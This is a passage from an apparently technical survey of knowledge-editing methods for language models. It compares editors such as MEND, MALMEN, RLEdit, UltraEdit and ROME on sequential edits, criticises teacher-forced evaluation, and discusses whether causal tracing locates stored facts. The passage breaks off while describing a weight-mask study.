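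Retraining the editor as the model changes helped little in one test. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, retrained MEND after every three batches of 20 edits. After 8,000 zsRE edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, MEND's success rate was zero with or without retraining. On Gemma 2, retraining raised it from zero to 8.84%. An out-of-date editor therefore can't be the whole problem. Retraining doesn't undo the damage from earlier edits, and the new editor has to learn from a model that may already be badly damaged.

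### Training on ten edits in a row

Hase and colleagues trained their improved version of KnowledgeEditor on sequences of edits. They named the training objective SLAG, for sequential, local and generalizing. For one edit, it is a weighted sum of five terms:

- the loss on the edited input
- the loss on its paraphrases
- the loss on claims that follow from the new fact
- the KL divergence on questions about the same subject whose answers should stay put
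- the KL divergence on random inputs.

They left out terms for which a dataset had no data, or which didn't help on it. For a sequence of $r$ edits, the objective adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sequential}} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i), \qquad \theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + g(x_i, y_i, a_i, \theta_{i-1}; \phi).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the five-term loss for edit $i$, and $\theta_i$ are the weights after the first $i$ edits. If the editor makes several passes per edit, the second formula repeats. The editor now has to learn updates that work on weights it has already changed.

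Backpropagating through the whole sequence would take more memory with every edit, so Hase and colleagues treated $\theta_{i-1}$ as fixed when computing the gradient for edit $i$, which keeps memory use constant. As a result, the editor gets no training signal about how one update affects the success of the next. The sum also has no term that measures whether the first edit still holds after the tenth.

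The table shows their results after ten edits:

| Dataset | Method | Success | Random answers kept | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | Tuned gradient descent | 82.71% | 40.49% | −2.38 |
| | Editor trained on single edits | 0.10% | 0.05% | −20.98 |
| | Editor trained on ten in a row | 87.57% | 47.19% | −1.74 |
| Wikidata5m | Tuned gradient descent | 56.82% | 26.37% | −3.96 |
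| | Editor trained on single edits | 0% | 0% | −10.05 |
| | Editor trained on ten in a row | 58.27% | 27.76% | −3.62 |
| FEVER | Tuned AdamW | 92.81% | 91.86% | +1.16 |
| | Editor trained on single edits | 74.13% | 39.86% | −27.13 |
| | Editor trained on ten in a row | 91.27% | 70.30% | −11.96 |

The editor trained on single edits installed 94.29% of its zsRE targets when it made one edit at a time. After ten edits in a row, the model kept almost none of its other answers. Training the editor on sequences of edits fixed most of this, and it then beat gradient descent on every zsRE measure in the table.

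Gradient descent also got worse with repeated edits. Its success rate on zsRE fell from 99.36% for single edits to 82.71%, and the share of random answers it preserved fell from 74.73% to 40.49%. So part of the difficulty comes from repeated editing, whatever the method. On FEVER, an ordinary optimiser (AdamW, a variant of Adam) was still clearly the better choice after ten edits, because the trained editor changed far more of the other verdicts.

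In another warning about earlier results, Hase and colleagues say that ordinary optimisers are strong competitors when properly tuned. They chose the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps separately for each dataset. On single Wikidata5m edits, tuned gradient descent succeeded 98.05% of the time, compared with 87.59% for their own editor and 74.57% for the retrained KnowledgeEditor. Their editor's advantages on that dataset were in handling paraphrases and leaving other answers unchanged.

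They also warn that correcting a wrong answer is harder than switching to an alternative to which the model already assigns high probability. The gap on zsRE was only three points, but success rates measured on such alternatives still overstate how well an editor fixes mistakes.

### Merging thousands of edits into one update

Another way to avoid the problem of moving weights is to make all the edits at once. Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, built MALMEN to do this. It uses the same hypernetwork architecture as MEND but combines the results differently.

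Where MEND simply adds up its updates, MALMEN first works out what each update $S_j$ does to its own input $u_j$, which is to change the layer's output by $d_j = S_j u_j$. It then looks for a single update $S$ that comes as close as possible to making all of these changes together. With the inputs $u_j$ as the columns of a matrix $U$ and the changes $d_j$ as the columns of $D$, this is a least-squares problem:

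$$\min_S \; \lVert SU - D \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert S \rVert^2, \qquad S^* = D U^\top (U U^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. The first edit has the input $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and the update $S_1 = (1, 0)$, so it should raise the output by 1. The second has the input $u_2 = (1, 1)$ and the update $S_2 = (-0.5, -0.5)$, so it should lower the output by 1. Adding the two updates gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, which raises the output for $u_1$ by only 0.5 and leaves the output for $u_2$ unchanged. Least squares with $\lambda = 0$ gives $(1, -2)$, which makes both intended changes exactly.

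An exact solution usually exists only while the edits involve fewer independent inputs than the layer has dimensions. When they involve more, $S^*$ is the best compromise between the edits. The $\lambda$ term keeps the update small and makes the calculation possible when there are few edits, since $UU^\top$ then has no inverse. MALMEN learns $\lambda$ during training. Without $\lambda$, Tan and colleagues couldn't train the editor on BERT-base with 512 edits at once, and every score was zero on GPT-2.

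Switching from addition to least squares raised the success rate from 52.2% to 99.7% for 512 simultaneous zsRE edits to GPT-2. For 512 FEVER edits to BERT-base, it raised the success rate from 79.1% to 93.0% and the score on unrelated claims from 72.9% to 89.5%.

Training on thousands of edits also needs a lot of memory if it stores every intermediate result from both networks, so Tan and colleagues split backpropagation into two stages. The first computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the edited weights, and the size of this gradient doesn't depend on the number of edits. The second passes the gradient back through the hypernetwork a few tokens at a time.

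Tests of MALMEN covered up to 16,384 edits in one update. On GPT-J, that many edits took MALMEN 12.25 hours on one graphics card, including training, while MEMIT took 33.75 hours. With 8,192 edits, 99.7% succeeded and 92.8% carried over to paraphrases. But MALMEN didn't handle reversed questions, so after an edit about the capital of France, the model still couldn't use the fact to say which country has Paris as its capital.

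### Training on long sequences

Li and colleagues developed RLEdit for corrections that arrive over time, whereas MALMEN needs them all in advance. They describe it in terms of reinforcement learning, with the hypernetwork as the agent, each weight update as an action, and the negative of a loss as the reward. The loss is differentiable, so training can backpropagate its total over a sequence of edits into the hypernetwork. In practice, the method is close to SLAG with much longer sequences and some extra terms.

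After step $t$, the loss is roughly

$$\sum_{i=t-10}^{t} 0.95^{\,t-i}\,\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit},i} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_i\bigr) + 0.0001\,\lVert \Delta W_t \rVert^2.$$

The sum covers the current correction and the ten before it. The correction from ten steps ago has about 60% of the current one's weight, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Overwriting recent corrections therefore raises the loss, which isn't guaranteed with SLAG's sum. The KL term compares the current model with the original, so it covers all the drift since the first edit. The last term penalizes large updates.

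Li and colleagues made 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 in 400 batches of 20 and tested the model only at the end. They compared RLEdit with several editors, including AlphaEdit, which calculates its updates without a hypernetwork and restricts them to directions that should preserve existing knowledge.

| Method | Edited inputs (efficacy) | Paraphrases (generalisation) | Unrelated inputs (specificity) |
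|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 89.42% | 87.32% | 44.78% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.83% | 81.48% | 29.09% |
| Fine-tuning | 17.10% | 16.73% | 8.27% |
| MALMEN | 9.87% | 9.00% | 2.11% |
| MEND | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

MALMEN's low score here illustrates that making thousands of edits in one update is a very different test from making hundreds of updates in a row. On Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit failed completely, while RLEdit still reached 71.12% on edited inputs.

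The ranking of RLEdit and AlphaEdit depends on the test. With batches of 100 zsRE edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit was ahead on edited inputs and paraphrases up to 10,000 edits:

| Total edits | RLEdit: edited inputs | AlphaEdit: edited inputs | RLEdit: paraphrases | AlphaEdit: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 88.65% | 94.47% | 83.91% | 91.13% |
| 5,000 | 85.46% | 93.76% | 80.68% | 88.65% |
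| 10,000 | 86.45% | 89.60% | 83.07% | 86.75% |
| 15,000 | 87.81% | 84.43% | 85.13% | 78.28% |
| 20,000 | 91.38% | 77.74% | 89.93% | 70.01% |

On CounterFact, AlphaEdit still scored 13 points higher than RLEdit on paraphrases after 10,000 edits. But RLEdit's scores barely fall as edits accumulate, and it takes about 0.22 seconds per edit, including training, compared with about six seconds for AlphaEdit.

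Nearly all of RLEdit's gain comes from training on sequences of edits. Without it, the success rate after 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 fell from 88.65% to 0.62%. Removing the loss on earlier edits hardly changed the success rate and lowered the paraphrase score by 2.68 points. Li and colleagues call this loss one of the key factors in reaching more than 10,000 edits, but they tested its removal only at 2,000.

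### What specificity measures

The specificity scores for zsRE count matches with the dataset's answers, so they don't measure retain accuracy. For example, one unrelated question is who plays Alec Ramsay in *The Black Stallion*, and the model scores a point for answering "Kelly Reno", regardless of its answer before the edits.

These scores therefore need to be compared with the unedited model's, which *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports as 38.93% for Llama 3 on unrelated zsRE questions. RLEdit scored 44.78%, so its edits must have changed some wrong answers to right ones. For example, a model that answered 39 of 100 questions correctly before editing could reach 45 by keeping 29 of those answers and getting 16 others right. AlphaEdit's 29.09% suggests that the model lost knowledge, but neither score shows what share of answers stayed the same.

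The difference is even larger on UltraEditBench, a set of about two million edits that Gu and colleagues generated from Wikidata. Llama 3 scored 27.24% on the benchmark's unrelated questions before editing and 68.73% after 20,000 edits with their method. Many of the answers must have changed for the score to rise by 41 points, although Gu and colleagues present high specificity as evidence that unrelated knowledge is unaffected. The edits may have taught the model the dataset's answer style.

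### Later editors

UltraEdit, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, has no trained editor at all. For each correction, it takes the same two vectors as MEND, the layer's input $h$ and the error signal from backpropagation. It normalises both, and then scales the normalised error signal $\tilde v$ by the squared length of the normalised input $\tilde h$:

$$v_i = -\eta\,\lVert \tilde h_i \rVert^2\, \tilde v_i.$$

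This has the same form as the change that an ordinary gradient step makes to the output for its own input. With the original inputs $h_i$ as the rows of $H$ and the changes $v_i$ as the rows of $V$, UltraEdit combines the edits by least squares:

$$\Delta\theta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1} H^\top V.$$

Apart from the transposed notation, this is MALMEN's solution with $\lambda = 1$. UltraEdit replaces the hypernetwork with a running mean and standard deviation, which it updates with every batch so that the normalisation keeps up with the changing model. When Gu and colleagues froze these statistics, average success after 20,000 zsRE edits fell from 84.47% to 1.11%. This supports the idea that outdated normalisation alone can ruin an editor, although MEND differs from UltraEdit in other ways too.

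They compared the methods after 20,000 zsRE edits in batches of 100:

| Base model | Method | Edited inputs | Paraphrases | Unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 36.76% | 35.83% | 38.93% |
| | AlphaEdit | 74.34% | 67.85% | 22.94% |
| | RLEdit | 91.34% | 89.68% | 41.94% |
| | UltraEdit | 90.07% | 87.36% | 49.51% |
| Mistral 7B | none | 44.46% | 43.55% | 48.08% |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
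| | RLEdit | 72.57% | 68.87% | 23.17% |
| | UltraEdit | 85.30% | 80.80% | 47.38% |
| GPT-J 6B | none | 27.22% | 26.42% | 27.33% |
| | AlphaEdit | 50.23% | 43.31% | 12.54% |
| | RLEdit | 73.34% | 68.93% | 22.00% |
| | UltraEdit | 78.03% | 72.42% | 27.05% |

UltraEdit did better than RLEdit everywhere except at installing facts in Llama 3, where RLEdit was slightly better. This is a serious challenge to hypernetwork editors because UltraEdit needs no training data and ran more than seven times as fast as the previous best method. Gu and colleagues found that 20,000 edits with RLEdit noticeably lowered Llama 3's score on a test of logical relations between sentences, while UltraEdit left it almost unchanged. After two million edits from UltraEditBench, UltraEdit still scored 83.45% on edited inputs.

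MeG, the method by Wan and colleagues, keeps the base model's weights fixed and adds an extra neuron whose weights are generated for each question. The researchers first train a separate neuron for every correction by gradient descent. They then train a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use, to produce the right neuron from the text of the question. The diffusion model is trained on the same edits it is supposed to learn, so later corrections would require more training.

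MeG uses a second network to detect whether a question concerns an edit. Wan and colleagues randomly assign each edited question to one of ten classes and train the network to memorise the assignments. Its class predictions are then confident for questions similar to the edited ones and uncertain for others. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, MeG sets the extra neuron's weights to zero, so the original model answers.

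The diffusion model mainly helps with paraphrases. Replacing it with a simple feed-forward network lowered the paraphrase score after 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 from 61.33% to 45.49%, but lowered success on freely written answers only from 98.90% to 95.84%. The simpler version also trained in a tenth of the time.

HiEdit and HORSE both keep a hypernetwork. HiEdit builds on MEND's two vectors, and HORSE differs from MALMEN in how it spreads an edit's effect over the weights. Neither is in the main comparisons for UltraEdit or MeG, so those results don't show which of the four is best.

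### Teacher forcing

Many of these scores come from the usual editing test, which uses teacher forcing. At every step, the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer, even if the model would have written different ones.

Suppose the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name treated as one token. Suppose also that the edited model would begin its answer with "Marie".

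| Text supplied after the question | Model's next token | Correct token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Marie | Wilhelm | no |
| Wilhelm | Conrad | Conrad | yes |
| Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Röntgen | yes |

With teacher forcing, this edit scores 67% because two of the three tokens match. If the model generated the answer without teacher forcing, it might write "Marie Curie" and score zero.

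An edited model can also get a perfect score and still fail. If the model gets all three tokens right with teacher forcing, and always generates its most probable token, it will also generate all three without teacher forcing. But the usual test checks only those three tokens, not what the model generates next. Yang and colleagues found that an edited model went on to repeat Röntgen's name over and over. In another case, the correct answer was "April 1st", and the model wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". Both answers pass with teacher forcing but fail when the model's own output determines where the answer ends.

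### How much of the score remains

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues made single edits with six editors on three models and compared the usual test with their realistic one. Average success fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, and from 95.6% to 38.9% on their own dataset, QAEdit.

The realistic test changes four things at once, so teacher forcing accounts for only part of these drops. Separate experiments with 3,000 QAEdit edits to Llama 3 measured the effect of adding the changes one by one. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a copy of one layer's weights.

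| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Add task instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Let the model write its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| Have another model judge the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

All four editors' scores fell most when the model was allowed to continue past the length of the target. Some of this fall reflects real editing failures, such as the model contradicting its own answer. But the judge's instructions also reject a correct answer that the model repeats, even though a reader would still find the right name. Models without instruction training often keep writing after an answer even when they haven't been edited, so the edit may not be responsible for every such failure. ROME's 23-point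 fall in the last step is probably an upper estimate of how much wrong information the usual test misses there.

### A thousand edits under the realistic test

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another. The results for Llama 2 were as follows:

| Editor | Success: usual test | Success: realistic test | Unrelated answers: usual test | Unrelated answers: realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
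| FT-M | 97.3% | 53.1% | 42.0% | 7.2% |
| WISE | 80.2% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 37.0% | 1.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ROME | 11.4% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 5.7% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning edited the most facts successfully, just as tuned optimisers had done well in 2021, but it changed most unrelated answers. GRACE preserved unrelated answers by keeping its edits outside the weights, but almost none of its edits worked.

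Batching the edits didn't help MEND, which scored zero with every batch size from 1 to 16, even after only 100 edits. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. When the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, the first batch worked well initially but failed as more batches were added. Later batches were also less successful from the start.

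These results are strong evidence against using MEND or ROME for long sequences of edits. Yang and colleagues didn't test MALMEN, RLEdit or AlphaEdit, so it remains unclear whether those methods are suitable.

### Which results used teacher forcing

Wan and colleagues directly compared teacher forcing with free generation for MALMEN, scoring the answers both ways after making 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 at once. They also objected to the usual score on unrelated questions and measured how often the model's answer stayed the same, which is close to retain accuracy.

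| Editor | Edited inputs: forced | Edited inputs: free | Paraphrases: forced | Paraphrases: free | Unrelated answers kept: forced | Unrelated answers kept: free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.87% | 100.0% | 90.06% | 54.41% | 54.01% | 13.48% |
| MEMIT | 88.30% | 75.68% | 71.87% | 50.88% | 54.89% | 10.51% |
| MALMEN | 94.72% | 87.23% | 80.92% | 57.95% | 85.86% | 44.65% |
| MeG | 99.44% | 98.90% | 78.95% | 61.33% | 94.23% | 85.02% |

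MALMEN still installed most of the facts under free generation, but it preserved fewer than half of the unrelated answers. Testing with teacher forcing alone would have put that share at 86%. MeG's much better result depends heavily on the network that switches off its extra neuron. On Phi-2, a smaller model, removing that network cut the share of unrelated answers preserved under free generation from 91.14% to 48.92%.

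On CounterFact, MALMEN's success rate was about 92% both with and without teacher forcing. Most CounterFact answers are very short, so teacher forcing supplies few earlier tokens. But the share of unrelated answers that MALMEN preserved still fell from 23.52% with teacher forcing to 3.39% without it.

The original MALMEN, RLEdit and UltraEdit scores probably come from teacher forcing too. Tan and colleagues define the possible answers to a question as the model's vocabulary, so their score checks one token at a time. Li and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues, compare the target with the model's top prediction, and their definitions don't mention free generation. The unedited Llama 3's score of 36.76% on zsRE edits also looks like partial credit for matching tokens. Gu and colleagues also had another language model judge UltraEdit's written answers, and they report that UltraEdit still beat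 the other methods. Because of the cost, they did this only for zsRE and not after the two million edits.

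## Whether the updates show where facts are stored

KnowledgeEditor can change nearly every weight matrix in the base model, and its training doesn't specify which ones to change. De Cao and colleagues therefore suggest using it as a probe, since the weights it learns to change may show how a model encodes facts. They describe their analysis as very limited and leave a proper investigation to later work.

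### The updates in BART

De Cao and colleagues averaged the size of the weight changes over their zsRE edits to BART-base and plotted the result as a heatmap, with one cell for each type of matrix in each layer. The plot is for the KnowledgeEditor trained with paraphrases, but the version trained without them produced a similar heatmap.

| | Where the values were largest |
|---|---|
| Gradient | first encoder layer and last decoder layer |
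| Fine-tuning, all layers | spread almost evenly over the model |
| KnowledgeEditor | a few components, chiefly attention query and key matrices, and the bottom layer |

In an attention layer, the model compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much information to take from each one. The value matrix determines what that information is. KnowledgeEditor's edits therefore mostly changed how much the model takes from each token, and had less effect on what it takes. De Cao and colleagues found this surprising, and were also intrigued that the edits focused on the bottom layer, because earlier work had concluded that image classifiers memorise in their top layers.

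The even spread under fine-tuning comes from the optimiser, RMSProp, which divides each gradient entry by a running average of its recent size. At the first step there is only one gradient to average, so every entry becomes the same size and keeps only its sign. A weight with a gradient of 1 then moves as far as a weight with a gradient of 0.0001. Most edits needed only one step, so the heatmap for fine-tuning contains almost no information about facts.

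De Cao and colleagues also compared the direction of the updates with that of the gradient, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.451 for fine-tuning updates and about −0.02 for KnowledgeEditor's, whether or not it was trained with paraphrases. The researchers suggest that the editor may turn the gradient towards a direction that preserves more knowledge, or that the space may be so large that cosine similarity quickly falls to near zero and hides a real resemblance.

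Under the second explanation, two updates could be identical in one small component, which makes up 2% of each update's squared length, and unrelated everywhere else. Their cosine similarity would then be 0.02, even if the shared component produced all of the updates' useful effects. But chance alone probably doesn't explain a similarity of this size. Two random directions in a space of 100 million weights typically have a similarity of about 0.0001, though the figure would be higher if a few thousand weights dominated the updates.

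In the same comparison, the editors trained with and without paraphrases had a similarity of only 0.183. They changed similar components of the same model, but their changes to individual weights were quite different. This figure matters more for the idea of a probe than the previous one, because we would expect two editors to agree more closely if the updates traced a fixed storage place.

### From a changed weight to a stored fact

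The heatmap is weak evidence about where BART stores facts. De Cao and colleagues call the updates sparse but give no measure of sparsity, such as the share of the total change that falls in the tenth of the matrices that change most. Averaging over edits also hides any differences between facts, so the heatmap wouldn't show whether the model kept facts about capitals in one place and facts about spouses in another. And the size of a weight change doesn't show how much it affects the output.

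KnowledgeEditor can't edit embeddings, biases or layer norms, so its updates can't show whether a fact depends on one of these, such as the embedding of "Namibia".

The update formula may also favour concentration without any sparsity penalty, though this is inferred from the formula and no experiment has tested it. Within each matrix, a softmax divides a fixed total among the rows. In a matrix with 768 rows, if the column factors stay the same, giving the whole total to one row produces a mask with an $L_2$ norm about 28 times that of an even split ($\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$). Picking a few rows is therefore an easy way to get a strong update. Closing a matrix's gate also prevents any damage from changes to that matrix, so the constraint on other answers can push training towards leaving only a few gates open.

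The softmax could even make updates larger in attention matrices than in some feed-forward ones, because an even split gives each row 1/768 of the total in an attention matrix but only 1/3,072 in a feed-forward matrix with 3,072 rows. This effect can't explain why the query and key matrices changed more than the value matrices, which have the same shape, so that difference is the hardest part of the heatmap to attribute to the formula.

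Several controls would help:

- Training the editor again from other random seeds would show whether it settles on the same matrices each time.
- Edits about invented people would show what happens when the model has no stored fact. If the same matrices change, the heatmap shows where the editor prefers to write.
- Locking the favoured matrices and retraining would show whether the editor needs them. If it succeeds just as often with other matrices, they can't be the only place where an edit works.
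- Separate heatmaps for different kinds of fact would show whether the location depends on the fact at all.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues looked for facts without editing anything at first. Their method, causal tracing, measures which internal states a correct answer depends on. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the answer is Seattle:

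1. The clean run uses the normal prompt and records the model's internal state at every token and layer.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. The restoration run repeats the corrupted run but copies one state back from the clean run.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability it brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = p_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

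Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

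In a further test, they restored a state but held the later feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored information about a subject once the model has processed the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

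KnowledgeEditor's heatmap instead points to attention matrices and the bottom layer, but it comes from a different model and a different kind of measurement. GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so it can't identify the subject until the end of the name. BART's encoder processes the whole question in both directions, so the last token of the name has no such special role. Tracing measures how important activations are for an existing answer, while the heatmap shows which weights an editor changed to produce a new one.

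### ROME's rank-one update

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by building an editor based on it, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key $k$ is the vector that enters the matrix when the model processes a subject, and the value $Wk$ is the vector that the layer adds to the model's hidden state. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME must change $W$ so that the key for "Space Needle" produces a new value.

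It gets the key, $k_*$, by running the model on the subject after 50 short random texts and averaging the results. It finds the value, $v_*$, by gradient descent, looking for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. A KL term keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing. The weight change then follows from a formula:

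$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among keys. Substituting $k_*$ into the first equation gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the new value is exact. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. This update has the same form as MEND's, with $C^{-1}k_*$ in place of $\tilde u$, but ROME calculates this vector from statistics, whereas MEND learns it.

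A small example shows why $C$ helps. Take $k_* = (1, 1)$, and suppose that other keys lie mostly along the first direction, with

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $C^{-1}k_* = (1/9,\ 1)$. A common key, $(1, 0)$, receives $\tfrac{1/9}{10/9} = 10\%$ of the change intended for $k_*$, compared with 50% without $C$. The drawback is that rare keys such as $(0, 1)$ receive 90% instead of 50%.

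Meng and colleagues applied ROME at every layer and at several token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, and carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18. They took this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation that they understood where and how the model stores facts. ROME's good CounterFact scores, with few changes to neighbouring subjects, support the claim that layer 18 is a suitable place to write a fact, but they don't show whether the old fact was stored there.

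### Does tracing predict the best layer to edit?

Tracing and editing agreed on average, which can happen even when tracing is useless for individual facts. Suppose that layer 10 is the best place to edit every fact, while tracing points to layer 5 for half of the facts and layer 15 for the rest. Both average to layer 10, but tracing never identifies the right layer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the feed-forward layers and then edited the model at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

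$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so facts with larger effects were slightly harder to change. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. For many facts the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing in layers 4 to 9 still worked.

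They then measured the share of variation in rewrite scores that each factor accounted for ($R^2$). The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% and the tracing effect for 1.6%. The two together accounted for 94.8%, so the tracing effect added only 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. But tracing also explained little on paraphrases, where the choice of layer left much more of the variation unexplained. Layer choice accounted for only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's paraphrase scores, and tracing added just 2.4 points. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE questions, and for a second way of locating facts, which sets internal states to zero.

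Hase and colleagues next devised four other editing tasks, meant to be more like tracing, and tested each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning with a weight limit. For each task, the table gives the method for which tracing helped most. The true answer for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" is Spain.

| Task | Method | $R^2$, layer only | $R^2$, layer and tracing |
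|---|---|---|---|
| Install a false answer, such as Sweden | fine-tuning, five layers | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Install the answer given when the subject is noisy | ROME | 0.294 | 0.310 |
| Erase "Spain" | fine-tuning, one layer | 0.643 | 0.646 |
| Make "Spain" more probable | fine-tuning, five layers | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Produce "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | fine-tuning, five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |

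The last task, called Fact Forcing, copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even on this task, tracing added only 3.2 points. Tracing didn't help with erasing a fact, where we might most expect to need the fact's location. It also didn't help more for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

Hase and colleagues propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," which would explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. The proposal fits an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle feed-forward layers could hold a given fact. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where the model carries factual information while it processes a prompt, which is a different question from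 where to intervene. They also credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token as a good position for edits.

Later work on *masked diffusion* models shows that the answer can vary widely between models. These models produce text by filling in masked tokens, not necessarily from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing success across the layers of two of them. The correlation was 0.98 for LLaDA but 0.33 for Dream, where edits kept working in layers with weak tracing effects. The high figure for LLaDA doesn't contradict the 2023 study, because it is again a correlation across layers rather than across individual facts.

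### Edits that work in several places

On GPT-J, MEND edits feed-forward matrices in the last three of 28 layers, while ROME edits layer 6, and both usually get the model to give the new answer. KnowledgeEditor edited facts in BART largely by changing attention weights. If a successful edit showed where a fact was stored, GPT-J would have to store its facts in both early and late layers.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, found something similar in Mamba, a language model with neither attention nor feed-forward layers. Mamba processes text with a recurrent state, and each of its blocks has three large projection matrices. Tracing on 400 facts again showed a strong effect at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers. But no component of Mamba was important only there, whereas in transformers the feed-forward layers are.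 ROME could install facts by changing any one of the three matrices, over a wide range of layers.

The location still made some difference. Edits to the matrix that feeds the recurrent state carried over poorly to paraphrases in early layers, and edits to the gating matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers. Edits to the output matrix worked best, which fits its stronger effect in tracing. These results from Sen Sharma and colleagues give tracing some support at the level of whole components, even though edits worked at several locations.

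In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the inference more directly. They repeated an earlier study that had found 16 attention heads (parallel units within attention layers), out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, that seemed to encode truthfulness. The earlier study had picked the heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, then shifted those activations to make the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch found that the same kind of shift had much less effect at 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

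They then replaced the fixed shift with the best edit that training could find for a given set of heads. Random heads now did about as well as the chosen ones, and often matched fine-tuning of the attention output matrices throughout the model. Next they tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had looked promising by the original criterion.

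Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit at some location is little or no evidence that the behaviour is encoded there. They studied truthfulness, which is a broad tendency, and a single fact might be more local. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But the result is directly relevant to KnowledgeEditor, which is also trained to find effective edits. Training can find a change that works at a location regardless of what the model had stored there.

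### Whether an edit removes the old fact

If editors find a fact and overwrite it, the old answer should be gone afterwards. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this for ROME and MEMIT. They trained a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the edited weight matrix and so removes some of its entries. One mask had to work for 3,000 different CounterFact edits. Its training rewarded making the old answer more probable than the new one, while a limit kept the number of removed weights small and a KL term held outputs close to the original model's. They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on:

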